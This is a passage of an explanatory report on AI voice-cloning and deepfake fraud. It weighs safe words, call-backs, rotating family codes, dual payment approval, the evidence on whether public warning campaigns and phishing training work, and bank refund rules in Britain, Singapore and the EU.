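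Newer codecs may make detection even harder. Some use a neural network to compress speech and rebuild it at the other end, much as a cloning system's decoder does. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports tests with seven such codecs. They reduced detectors' accuracy sharply, while conventional formats such as MP3 reduced it moderately. Detectors that had learned to treat traces of a codec as evidence of a fake were affected most, because that rule fails when genuine calls contain those traces too.

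### The British tests and police tools

Accuracy on a company's own recordings is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a criminal case. The British government has developed a framework for testing detectors more realistically, with help from technology companies, academics and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to INTERPOL's newsletter *Innovation Snapshots* (2026), the framework puts commercial detectors through standard tests based on reported crimes, including fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. Police can use the results to choose a product, and technology companies can use them to improve detection on their platforms.

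The newsletter gives no scores for any product. For phone scams, useful scores would cover short, compressed recordings from recent generators and include the rate of false alarms on real callers.

Even an excellent detection tool would usually help police too late for the victim. Police need a recording, and most people don't record a call from a relative. The Singapore police could list the faults in the Zoom meeting with a fake Lawrence Wong because they had obtained footage, but by then the victim had already paid. Their analysis may still help to convict someone or warn others. Many forces can't yet do this work. INTERPOL found in *Forged Realities* that most forces in Southeast Asia were at an early stage of training officers to detect and investigate synthetic media.

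Software to protect someone during a call would have to run on the phone or network and identify a cloned voice within seconds. Barrington and colleagues point out that this would involve monitoring private conversations, and that a detector that misses clones could give people a false sense of security. They also discuss inaudible watermarks, which a voice generator could add to its speech for a phone to detect. But scammers could choose a generator that adds none, and some capable voice-cloning models already run on an ordinary laptop, outside any company's control.

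## Safe words, call-backs and other ways to check a caller

A scammer with a clone of a grandson's voice doesn't know everything the grandson knows, doesn't have his phone and can't answer calls to his relatives. People can use each of these gaps to check a caller without judging whether the voice or picture is real. These checks also work against a human mimic who doesn't use AI.

### Three checks and what they need

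A safe word is a secret word that a family or team agrees on in advance. Anyone who doubts a caller's identity asks for it. This works only if outsiders don't know the word, the person who gets the call remembers to ask, and the caller has to say it first. The person who gets the call must also be willing to refuse a request for money if the answer is wrong.

In a call-back, the person ends the contact and reaches the supposed caller through a number or account already known to belong to the real person. This requires no prior agreement, but the number must come from a source other than the caller, such as an address book or an old contract. The check works only if the real person still controls the phone or account and someone answers.

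Under dual approval, a company releases a payment only after two people have approved it, with the second person checking the request independently. The payment system must prevent one employee from releasing the money alone, even on the chief executive's orders.

None of these checks works when a scammer has invented an online partner, and a safe word agreed with that partner would only confirm that the next call comes from the same scammer. For such cases, the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) gives the simpler rule of never sending money to people known only online or by phone.

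### Who recommends a safe word

The FBI published that notice on 3 December 2024, the day INTERPOL launched Think Twice, and the first tip in the notice is to agree on a secret word or phrase with family. The FBI repeated the advice in May 2025 and again that December (FBI, 2025). In July 2026, Ferraro (2026), a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, recommended a secret phrase for close colleagues as well as relatives in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, given to a US Senate committee. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports similar advice from a marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion and says that a familiar voice lowers people's defences.

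The advice is also common in Asia. According to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026), Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau, Hong Kong's Investor and Financial Education Council and the police in Shizuoka, Japan, all recommend a code word. The Japanese advice concerns *ore-ore* ("it's me") fraud, in which callers pose as a son, grandchild or other relative, with or without a cloned voice.

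Besides recommending a safe word, the FBI and Ferraro both tell people to look for distorted hands and wrong shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. But the FBI says in the same notice that AI-generated content can be difficult to identify. Someone who follows all of this advice may decide that the voice sounds right and never ask for the safe word.

### Choosing, sharing and replacing the word

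A safe word should be easy to remember and hard for an outsider to guess. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* advises against common passwords, birthdays and pets' names. WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word*, published in September 2026 by the security company ESET, also rules out favourite sports teams.

A safe word does not have to be as strong as a password, because software can try millions of passwords, but a caller who makes more than one or two wrong guesses exposes the scam. If a family picks at random from 1,000 ordinary words, a single guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. Most people don't pick at random, so the advice concentrates on words to avoid.

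Sources differ on how to share and keep the word. The National Cybersecurity Alliance says families can share it in person or over a secure, encrypted channel, and suggests storing it in a password manager. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends sharing it in person and memorising it. Sharing it in person is safer because a criminal who later takes over an account can read its old messages, even if they were encrypted when sent. A password manager is also little use to a teenager who has lost her phone and is calling from a stranger's.

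Families also need to practise using a safe word. In 2023 The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* described a digital security executive, Dan Woods, who had rehearsed a code word with his daughters. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests occasional tests, perhaps as a game. WeLiveSecurity advises telling relatives that they will probably never need the word, to avoid frightening them.

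A family should change its safe word if anyone posts a hint about it online, even by accident, or says it to a caller who might have been an impostor, since anyone who hears the word can use it later. The National Cybersecurity Alliance also recommends a different word for each group, so that a leak at the office doesn't expose the family.

### Hard cases for a safe word

A safe word that appears on social media, such as the name of the family dog, is weakest against the callers it is meant to stop. A scammer who has cloned a daughter's voice had to find a recording of her somewhere, quite possibly on the same account where the dog's name appears under dozens of holiday photos. A security specialist quoted by CBS News describes phone scams as a mass operation that works through thousands of people, and a caller of that kind may know nothing about the dog.

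A scammer can claim to be too injured or shocked to give the word, and a real daughter might forget it after a car crash. The earlier illustration assumed that one in ten urgent requests for money comes from a clone. If 30 per cent of real relatives in distress can't give the word, and no scammer can, then out of 100 requests, 10 scammers and 27 real relatives fail the test, while 63 real relatives pass.

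Under these assumptions, a caller who gives the right word is genuine, but 27 of the 37 callers who fail are also real relatives. Failure is a reason to call back before paying, not proof of fraud. The delay should do an injured relative little harm, because the family can call an ambulance, which is more urgent than a bank transfer, without paying the caller.

The caller may also pass the phone to a "lawyer", as in the Florida case. A lawyer may not know the family's safe word, but he can ask his client for it. If he says his client can't speak, the family still can't tell who he is and should call back.

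A child who forgets the safe word needs another way to prove who they are. WeLiveSecurity advises relatives to ring back on the number in their address book or write to an existing family group. AARP, an American organisation for older people, passes on a researcher's suggestion that people who worry about forgetting a word use a private family story instead. Parents should avoid giving hints, because a hint would help an impostor just as much.

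Scammers can also get the safe word from the victim. The head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, told CBS News that in some incidents the victim had said the word before the caller did. A frightened father might ask, for example, "Is it still 'pineapple'?" The remedy is a strict rule that the caller always says the word first, however upset they sound.

The last case is a relative whose account a criminal has taken over. According to Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 14 per cent of Americans have had a scammer take over and use one of their social media accounts. The message comes from the relative's real account and appears below years of genuine conversation, and a call-back through the same app reaches the criminal. A safe word still works if nobody has ever typed it in the account's messages. An ordinary phone call also works,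 since control of a social media account doesn't normally give a criminal control of the phone number.

Recorded messages make this kind of fraud easier because the scammer can prepare each reply. TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’* reports that a Hong Kong man lost about $1.27 million to criminals who impersonated his father in AI-generated WhatsApp voice notes. A son who receives such a note can ask for the safe word before replying to anything else, or call his father's usual number.

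### A code that changes

A fixed word is less safe every time someone says it aloud. Eden, in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, a blog post of November 2026, proposes replacing it with the kind of six-digit code that people use to sign in to websites. Each member of the family scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, which stores a secret key *K*. The app then calculates

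code = *f*(*K*, ⌊*t* / 30⌋)

where *t* is the time in seconds, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and *f* is a standard function that produces six digits. Every phone in the family shows the same code, and it changes every 30 seconds.

During a call, the person in doubt asks for the first three digits, and the caller then asks for the last three. This lets them check each other with one code. Three digits allow 1,000 combinations, so an impostor has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing them, the same as for a word picked at random from a list of 1,000.

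If the victim says the code first, a scammer can use it only briefly because the digits soon expire. But anyone holding a relative's unlocked phone can read out the right digits, and each additional phone with the key increases that risk. Relatives who struggle with apps may also not find the code in time.

Reading out family codes from an authenticator app may also be a risky habit. In notices from May and December 2025, the FBI tells people never to send anyone a two-factor code by email or message, because criminals use these codes to break into accounts. The family code doesn't give access to any account, but a grandmother who is used to reading it out may be easier to trick into reading out her bank code.

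Neither a safe word nor a code helps if a criminal is forcing the real relative to make the call. Both also fail if scammers relay the answers between two victims. One scammer could call a mother posing as her daughter while an accomplice calls the daughter posing as her mother, and they could pass along whatever each victim says. This takes more work than an ordinary scam, and few gangs are likely to bother while most families have no safe word.

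### Hard cases for a call-back

Even an unplanned call-back can stop a scam. Ferraro describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly wired $9,000 in bail money in February 2020 after a call from his "son", and stopped only because his real son happened to phone him. The father believed the voice was an AI clone, but his son's call would have exposed a human mimic just as well.

Scammers often prepare a story that makes a call-back seem pointless. The caller in Florida said the police had taken her phone, and in the "Hi mum" messages that Eden describes, a supposed child claims to have broken their phone and to be writing from a new number. The right response is still to try the old number, because the real child may answer and expose the scam.

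A number the caller supplies is useless for checking, because it leads back to the scammers. This includes any number the caller gives for a "lawyer" or "police station". If the caller claims to be from a bank or other organisation, the FBI advises hanging up, looking up the organisation's number independently and dialling that. The number on the screen is also unreliable, since criminals can make a call appear to come from someone else's phone. Dialling that person's stored number avoids this problem because the new call goes to their real phone.

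If nobody answers, the family still can't tell whether the original call was genuine. The real daughter may be at work or asleep, and WeLiveSecurity warns that scammers may watch social media for a time when the person they imitate is abroad and not checking messages. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau suggests contacting other relatives and friends. The family can also try her workplace or the police station where she is supposedly in custody.

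The hardest case is a caller who won't let the victim hang up. Scammers plead for secrecy, and a supposed kidnapper can threaten to hurt the child if the call ends. The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises people to hang up even if the caller begs them not to, which is sound advice but hard for a parent to follow. Jennifer DeStefano, the target of an attempted scam, told a US Senate subcommittee that it is a human impulse to trust a family member's voice, according to Scientific American.

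A second phone lets someone check the caller's story without ending the call. Sharon Brightwell's grandson, for example, could in principle have texted his mother during the first call. Frightened people may not think of this, so families would do well to agree in advance that anyone else in the room will call to check.

### How many scams a safe word might stop

A safe word stops a scam only if several things go right, and the probabilities multiply:

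share of attempts stopped = *h* × *a* × *r*

Here *h* is the share of families that have a safe word, *a* is the share of those that remember to ask for it, and *r* is the share of those that refuse to pay when the answer is wrong. If 30 per cent have a safe word, half of them ask, and 90 per cent of those refuse, the word stops 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 13.5 per cent of attempts.

Survey data suggest that 30 per cent is too high. Malwarebytes' *Face Value* (2026) reports a consultant's March 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Only 18 per cent had created a family code word, although 81 per cent worried about someone stealing their family's likeness. Malwarebytes sells security software, so it benefits from that worry, but it has no obvious reason to understate how many people have code words. The other two inputs are still guesses.

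| Scenario | Have a word | Ask for it | Refuse if it is wrong | Attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 30% | 50% | 90% | 13.5% |
| With the survey figure | 18% | 50% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Everyone with a word asks for it | 18% | 100% | 90% | 16.2% |
| Every family has a word | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |

Practice could at most double the result, because half of the families with a safe word are already assumed to ask for it. Getting more families to agree on a word could raise the result more than fivefold. But practice and adoption are linked, since a family that picks a word only because of a poster may well forget it by the following year.

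The formula also counts attempts that would have failed anyway. If real calls succeeded as often as the cloned "sister" in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues (36.1 per cent), 361 of 1,000 attempts would succeed without a safe word. A word that stops 8.1 per cent of those would prevent about 29 losses, or fewer if the families who agree on a word are mostly cautious ones who would not have paid.

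A call-back doesn't depend on the 18 per cent, because almost everyone has their relatives' numbers. If people who try to call back reach the real person or another relative 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of those who get through then refuse to pay, only about 11 per cent of people would have to call back to match the 8.1 per cent (0.11 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.08). Hanging up on a sobbing daughter is harder than asking her for a word, but this is still a good argument for teaching the call-back at least as prominently as the safe word.

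Direct evidence would be better than such arithmetic, but the FBI, the National Cybersecurity Alliance and Ferraro all recommend safe words without citing any measurement of how often they stop a scam. The head of the Identity Theft Resource Center told CBS News that safe words are useful "if they are used properly", which is an expert's judgement and leaves open how often people do so.

Researchers could test this by extending the experiment that cloned the voices of relatives and friends in seven pairs. They would need many more pairs, half of which had agreed on a safe word some months before. They would mainly measure how many people ask for the word when a familiar voice calls without warning.

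### Personal questions and movement on camera

A family without a safe word can ask the caller something that only the real person would know. WeLiveSecurity and the National Cybersecurity Alliance suggest this as a backup. They can choose the question during the call, without preparation, so the scammer can't get the answer in advance by tricking another relative.

The answer to a personal question may be online. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), about half of the 1,696 American adults surveyed said they took online quizzes or surveys, or downloaded free apps, on social media. AARP warns that criminals can use quiz answers to get past the security questions on people's accounts. The name of a first school or a childhood pet is therefore a poor test. A question such as "What did you complain about at dinner on Sunday?" is better, unless the family discussed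 it in a chat that the scammer can read.

Asking the caller to switch to video, turn their head or pass a hand in front of their face is a weaker check. The National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends switching to video because a scammer is less likely to have prepared both a voice and a face, but still advises asking for the safe word. The Hong Kong romance ring swapped faces live on its calls, so a face that moves and responds no longer proves identity.

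Such a request mainly tests whether the person on screen is live. It can expose a recording. For example, the fake executives in the Arup fraud could not have turned their heads on request, if the police reconstruction is right. But a live face swap follows the scammer's own movements, so the victim has to notice a flicker or a badly drawn ear.

INTERPOL reports in *Forged Realities* that deepfakes can pass banks' liveness checks, in which software tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. So a worried parent looking at a small screen is unlikely to spot a fake more reliably.

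### Singapore's ACT and 3A

Singapore's official advice includes both kinds of check. The government launched its "I can ACT against scams" campaign in 2023, and INTERPOL says ACT stands for "Act, Check, Tell". The 3A method for suspected deepfakes (assess, analyse, authenticate) is part of "Check".

Two of the three steps in 3A depend on finding flaws. In the analysis step people look and listen for them, and in the authentication step software checks for them. Both steps are better suited to a video circulating online, such as the false investment advertisement with Lee Hsien Loong, than to a live call, because the viewer has time to replay the video and can't ask the speaker for a safe word. Few people on a live call could run a detection tool before the caller demands an answer.

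The assessment step can work on a call if it means asking whether the request makes sense. Telling someone also helps if the victim does it before paying, since a friend who hasn't heard the sobbing voice will find it easier to be sceptical. The Singapore police gave more direct advice in April 2026, telling people to confirm "through other sources" the identity of any caller who claims to be a friend. A call-back applies this principle, and it works however good the voice copy is.

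### Checks at work

Companies can make these checks compulsory, whereas a family has to rely on someone remembering them in a crisis. An employee who must call back before every large transfer doesn't have to judge whether the chief financial officer looks real. The rule also makes it easier to question a superior, because the employee can say that it applies to everyone.

Call-backs at work require a list of phone numbers that the company compiled before any request arrived. The trading firm that believed a fake supplier's email would probably have exposed the fraud by calling the number in an earlier contract, but a call to a number in that email would have reached the criminals. Teams can also use a safe word, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance recommends verification codes for financial or other sensitive requests.

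Payment limits reduce the loss when a check fails, but a limit on single payments is easy to get around. Arup's 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million, so a limit of HK$20 million per transfer might not have stopped any of them. A weekly limit on total payments to new recipients would have been much harder to avoid, because splitting the money into smaller payments doesn't change the total.

Two approvers help only if they check separately. Suppose that a fake would deceive each of them 30 per cent of the time. In general:

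chance that both approve = P(first is deceived) × P(second is deceived, given that the first is)

If the two approvers check independently, the chance is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 per cent. If the second always trusts the first, it is 0.30 × 1, or 30 per cent, the same as with one approver.

In the false-chairman scam of April 2026, at least two senior people handled the payments, but the published account mentions no separate check with the chairman before the money left. A second approver should call the person who supposedly gave the order on a known number, rather than accept a colleague's assurance or join the same video call.

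Scammers are most likely to get around such a rule by insisting on secrecy, and several of the Singapore victims had signed non-disclosure agreements. A company's payment rules can state that payments need a second approver even under a confidentiality agreement, and that a request to leave the approver out is a reason to stop the payment.

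## Whether public warnings prevent losses

A safe word or a call-back can stop a scam only if people know about it and remember it when the phone rings. INTERPOL's campaign relies on three videos, a slogan and repetition by police and news outlets to get them that far. The case for such a campaign rests on four premises:

1. Many people do not know how criminals use deepfakes.
2. A short warning can teach them.
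3. What they learn changes what they do under pressure, weeks or months later.
4. Warning the public is worth doing alongside measures by banks, online platforms and telephone companies.

### What people already know

INTERPOL cites no survey for its statement that public understanding "remains low", and most surveys measure worry or experience instead of knowledge. In the survey for Malwarebytes, most adults worried about someone stealing their family's likeness, so they had evidently heard of the threat, but few had a family code word.

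In 2024, while promoting "safe phrases", the British bank Starling reported that 46 per cent of adults surveyed in the UK did not know that voice-cloning scams existed. News coverage since then has probably reduced that share.

The premise is therefore probably true in a narrower form. Many people know that software can copy a voice, but fewer know how the scam usually unfolds, for example that the caller posing as a daughter soon hands over to someone posing as a lawyer. Fewer still have agreed with their family on a way to check who is calling, such as a code word. A video can show how the scam unfolds in a minute or two, but it can't ensure that families agree on a check.

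### How long a lesson lasts

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reviews earlier studies in which people did better on security quizzes, or at spotting fraudulent emails, soon after a lesson. The improvement was gone after four to five months in some of these studies, and after one month in another.

In two experiments published in 2022, Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce found that short online lessons made people less willing to invest in fraudulent offers. The effect lasted for months only if people also received a reminder. INTERPOL's Think Twice campaign ended 22 months before the deepfake videos appeared, so national police forces and banks would have to provide any reminders in between.

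A warning can also teach people to look for signs of fraud that they can't rely on. The EBA's *Online financial frauds and scams in an AI world* (2026), a leaflet from the European Union's banking authority, lists bad grammar, robotic voices and mismatched lip movements as signs of fraud, but then adds, correctly, that AI helps fraudsters to minimise errors in documents and that AI-generated speech can sound very natural. "Wait, validate" avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on spotting such signs.

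### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

The best evidence on whether such lessons change behaviour comes from phishing training at work. Employers send staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and show a lesson to anyone who clicks on the link. In a trial published by Ho and colleagues in 2025, UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them test emails over eight months in 2023. After a click, four groups saw different kinds of lesson, while the control group saw only an error page.

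Across the ten test emails, an average of 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the groups given lessons. The difference of about 1.7 percentage points is statistically significant but small, and the choice of email affected click rates far more. Fewer than 2 per cent clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday rules. By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of the staff had clicked at least once.

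The lessons may have achieved little because few employees read them through. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent. The 1.7-point average also includes employees who had never seen a lesson because they had not yet clicked on anything. The effect on those who did see one could be larger.

People who completed an interactive lesson, which asked them questions, had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who had not completed one. They may have been more careful people to begin with. But people who completed a lesson with only text and pictures did not have lower odds, which is some evidence that the questions helped. INTERPOL's videos are more like the text and pictures, since viewers only have to watch.

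The employees also had to take a general security course every year. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year behind. This is discouraging for a voluntary video, since even the mandatory course made no measurable difference to their behaviour.

### Why studies of training disagree

Other trials have found even less benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons given after someone clicked a phishing link could make people more susceptible to phishing. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest benefit. According to Ho and colleagues, though, employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences for failing again. If so, most of the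 benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists, which a public campaign can do cheaply.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much better results. It found that continuous training cut unsafe actions from 8.5 to 4.2 per cent within six months, and that employees who completed follow-up training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat a mistake. But unsafe actions could also have fallen because the later emails were easier to recognise. In the hospital trial, the most successful email drew about 17 times as many clicks as the least successful, so a halving is convincing evidence for training only when compared with a control group that received the same emails without training.

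*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) addresses another difficulty, that only people who click receive the lesson. The study analysed records of 17 test campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Of those who had clicked on one test email, 20.0 per cent clicked on the next, compared with 9.3 per cent of those who had not. This difference alone does not show that the lesson does harm, because the people who received it may already have been more likely to click.

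After adjusting for differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Much of the remaining difference arises because some people are persistently easier to deceive, regardless of experience. A general warning may do little for them.

Lessons that appealed to emotion, gave a simple rule of thumb or urged people to report the message largely removed the tendency to click again, while lessons that marked the suspicious details in the email slightly increased it. These results favour INTERPOL's approach of showing a situation and telling people what to do, although the university's lessons also differed in other ways, and none was a film.

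### From emails to telephone calls

Whether people click on a link is a poor guide to whether they would pay a scammer posing as a relative. An employee can click in a second without thinking. Sharon Brightwell had to get cash from the bank and wait for a driver, which gave her far more time to remember a warning, but she was also frightened for her daughter.

The hospital's employees also got a test email about once a month. Most people will rarely or never get an emergency call in a cloned voice, so they have to remember a warning for years without practice. But a demand for bail money is much more unusual than an email with a link, so people may more easily connect it with something they saw in a video.

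One older experiment did use the telephone. Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues warned people who had already been victims of telemarketing fraud (*Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, 2014). Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a mock scam. Some participants had been warned about that scam, and others about a different one.

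Both warnings reduced the number of people who accepted the offer outright. The warning about the same scam produced more firm refusals, but its effect faded over time, while the effect of the warning about a different scam did not. A campaign may therefore need both specific stories and a general rule, and INTERPOL's campaign includes both.

This is the most direct evidence that a warning can still work weeks later. But participants in the experiment received individual warnings, and the caller was a stranger with an offer, not someone imitating a relative in distress. The cloned "sister" in Heiding and colleagues' experiment was far more persuasive than the average scam, so a warning that works against a salesman could easily fail against a cloned relative.

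### The Macao case

According to INTERPOL, police in Macao were holding a community anti-fraud event when they discovered that one of the participants was being scammed. Criminals posing as public officials had convinced the victim to transfer money for a supposed fraud investigation. The police stepped in before the victim sent close to US$372,000. This happened during Operation First Light 2026, an operation against social engineering scams that INTERPOL coordinated in 97 countries and territories from January to April.

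The case shows that a well-timed warning can prevent a large loss. The warning may have worked because the victim was among police officers who could ask questions and explain that no real investigation works this way. INTERPOL's videos can prompt viewers to call the police, but viewers have to recognize for themselves that they are in trouble.

One case can't show how often this happens. INTERPOL does not say how many events the Macao police held, how many people attended, or how many of them lost money anyway. It chose the case for a press release about the operation's successes, and police cannot hear about a victim who attended and then sent the money without telling anyone. The victim also did not have to remember the warning for weeks, so the case is not evidence that the effect of warnings lasts. INTERPOL does not mention AI in connection with the case.

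### What a small effect is worth

A warning that fails most of the time can still save more money than it costs if it is cheap and reaches many people. Suppose a campaign reaches a million people, and one in 1,000 of them gets a convincing emergency call in the following year. If 36 per cent of those 1,000 people would pay, as with the cloned "sister", there are 360 victims.

The hospital training reduced clicks by about an eighth, from 13.8 to 12.0 per cent. If a video had the same relative effect on payments, 45 of the 360 would keep their money. If each would otherwise have lost $15,000, as Brightwell did, the campaign would prevent $675,000 in losses. Three short AI-generated videos probably cost much less than that, although the staff time may not.

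If only one in ten of the million people reached watches to the end and takes it in, the saving falls to about $68,000. The share of people who get such a call is invented, and the effect is taken from emails, so the calculation shows only that a modest effect can justify a modest cost.

### Distrust of genuine calls and recordings

Warnings may also make people doubt what is real. Müller and Choong concluded that listeners are already growing more suspicious of all speech, and as long as clones are rare, most suspicions fall on genuine callers. A father who has learned that any voice can be cloned might hang up on a daughter who really is in custody.

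A campaign can limit this harm by teaching people to check rather than doubt. If the father hangs up and calls his daughter's number or the police station, he can find out whether the story is true. A list of deepfake flaws wouldn't help him confirm that it is.

In court, the "liar's dividend" is the problem that people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. In *Forged Realities*, INTERPOL cites a case in which a defence team suggested that the plaintiffs' video might be a deepfake, arguing that the person in it was a public figure who had appeared in several AI-generated videos.

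A campaign could make jurors more willing to believe that a recording might be a deepfake. But the lawyers who made this argument relied on deepfakes that already existed, and they would very likely have thought of it without an INTERPOL video. A court can also question the person who made the recording and examine the file. The liar's dividend is therefore a weak reason not to warn the public about fraud, though it is a good reason to avoid slogans such as "you can't believe anything you see".

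### Blame for victims

A campaign that tells everyone how to avoid scams may make victims seem solely to blame for falling for one. INTERPOL's slogan, "Don't take the bait", carries some of this risk because it treats being scammed as the victim's mistake.

An INTERPOL official warned against blaming victims in an April 2026 interview with the news outlet Euractiv. Ground News' *Ai-Enkeltrick and Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the official as saying that victims "are less likely to report it" to the police, friends and family if people keep saying they did something wrong.

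Gout (2024) had made a similar point in *Words matter* when he was acting head of INTERPOL's police services. He objected to "pig butchering", a common name for investment fraud that begins with an online relationship. Criminals coined the phrase, and it compares their victims to animals. INTERPOL's campaigns use "romance baiting" instead.

Shame also adds to losses when it delays reporting, because the police recover more money when they learn of a fraud within days. A warning should therefore tell people whom to call after paying, and that scams fool clever and careful people too. Yasuhira's remark that anyone can fall victim helps make the second point.

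### Real police with AI faces, and false ones

Osaka's police have gone further than INTERPOL in using AI for public warnings about AI. In May 2026 they introduced AIko, an AI-generated "police chief" who presents crime prevention videos on YouTube. The South China Morning Post's *Meet AIko* (2026) reports that she explains the methods of scammers who pose as police officers, celebrities and romantic partners. People under 65 made up nearly half of Osaka's fraud victims in 2025, and the police hope the videos will reach younger viewers.

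AIko tells viewers that the police do not show identity cards or arrest warrants online, a rule that holds however real an officer looks. The woman from Kansai who spoke to "Inoue" could have ended the call at once if she had known this. Using an artificial officer does carry risks, because scammers in Japan impersonate police officers on video calls and AIko gets people used to seeing artificial officers on a screen. Scammers could also copy her easily, since she has no real face to compare with the copy. But viewers know that AIko is artificial, and she asks them for nothing.

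Criminals were impersonating police in Singapore days after INTERPOL launched its campaign there. On 23 October 2026 the Singapore Police Force warned of Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers promote services for recovering money lost to scams. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) reports that clicking an advertisement leads to an online form that asks for contact details and then for a one-time password sent by WhatsApp or text message. Anyone who enters the password may give the criminals access to an account.

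The offer will appeal most to people who have already lost money and may be desperate to get it back. The scammers exploit these victims' understandable trust in the police, as well as the advice in police campaigns to come forward.

The police advised people to "Add, Check and Tell". "Add" means installing the ScamShield app, which blocks scam calls and filters text messages. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* misquotes the first word as "Act".

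Scammers can impersonate the police without AI. In Eswatini, officers in Operation First Light found a replica of a Brazilian police station, with uniforms and signs, where scammers made video calls posing as Brazil's Federal Police. Criminals have also called people in Germany claiming to be from Europol or INTERPOL. According to tünews INTERNATIONAL, a German news service, the authorities responded that Europol does not call people and the police do not ask for money transfers by phone. Warnings that carry INTERPOL's name should include a similar rule about INTERPOL, because every successful campaign makes that name more useful to impostors.

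### What banks, platforms and telephone companies must do

INTERPOL presents awareness as one measure among several. According to INTERPOL, its secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, said in March 2026 that greater public awareness and cooperation between police and companies were both key. Companies can act even while the victim still believes the caller. Authorities can also block payments, as those in Singapore and Oman did when they used I-GRIP, INTERPOL's system for stopping payments across borders, to block the trading firm's payment to a false supplier.

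Companies' obligations vary by country. One important difference is whether the law covers authorised payments, which victims make themselves after being deceived. All three situations in INTERPOL's campaign can lead to such payments.

Britain gives these victims the strongest rights. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, banks must refund authorised payments up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money to another account in the UK. A bank can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer is vulnerable. Banks can also delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours.

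Singapore concentrates on stopping the payment. Since July 2025, its Protection from Scams Act has allowed the police to order banks to restrict a person's accounts for 30 days at a time if that person seems about to pay a scammer. The power is meant for victims who refuse to believe they are being deceived. Banks have also agreed to hold or reject transfers that would rapidly drain a large account. The country's Shared Responsibility Framework, under which banks and telephone companies may have to compensate victims, covers certain phishing scams in which the criminal makes the payment, but not payments that victims authorise themselves.

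European Union law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments but generally not authorised ones. Since October 2025, euro area banks have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a transfer. This can expose a fake supplier, but it does not help if a scammer posing as a lawyer gives the victim the real name of the person who lent the account.

In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed on new rules that would entitle customers to a refund if someone posing as their bank deceived them. Platforms that failed to remove content after a warning would have to reimburse banks for fraud that began with it. The transition period is longer than a year, so banks and platforms did not yet have to comply in late 2026.

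| | Britain | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a payment | Banks can delay it by up to 72 hours | Police can restrict accounts for 30 days at a time; banks hold some large transfers | Banks check the recipient's name; the new rules add duties to stop suspicious payments |
| Refund of an authorised payment | Yes, up to £85,000, within the UK | No general right | No general right; the new rules cover impersonation of the customer's bank |
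| Platforms | Must act against fraudulent content, but do not share the cost of refunds | Must follow government orders to act against scams | Must act on reports of illegal content; may owe banks money under the new rules |
| Telephone companies | Must block some calls with false numbers | Must filter scam text messages and may owe compensation for phishing | Must cooperate with banks against fraud under the new rules |

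A grandmother in Britain who transferred £10,000 to free her "grandson" would probably get almost all of it back. In Singapore or the EU, she would usually get it back only if the police or a bank stopped the money in time. Brightwell would have had no right to a refund under any of these systems because she paid in cash. Arup would have had no right to one either, because it was too large for the British rules and paid from Hong Kong.

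Duties imposed on platforms also leave gaps. In September 2025 the Singapore government ordered Facebook's owner, Meta, to act against scams on the site that impersonated senior members of the government. A year later, scammers were running Facebook advertisements that featured invented police officers. In Africa, banks, telephone companies and police do not share the necessary information fast enough. OCCRP's *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* reports that INTERPOL called the lack of real-time data sharing a "dangerous blind spot".

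### Who should bear the loss

Supporters of personal vigilance can point out that the victim often knows things the bank doesn't. A bank sees a customer with the right password sending money to a new account, as thousands do every day for good reasons, but only the customer can call the grandson who is supposedly asking for the money. Vigilance also protects people who pay in cash, send money abroad or give away information, and a domestic refund scheme covers none of these cases.

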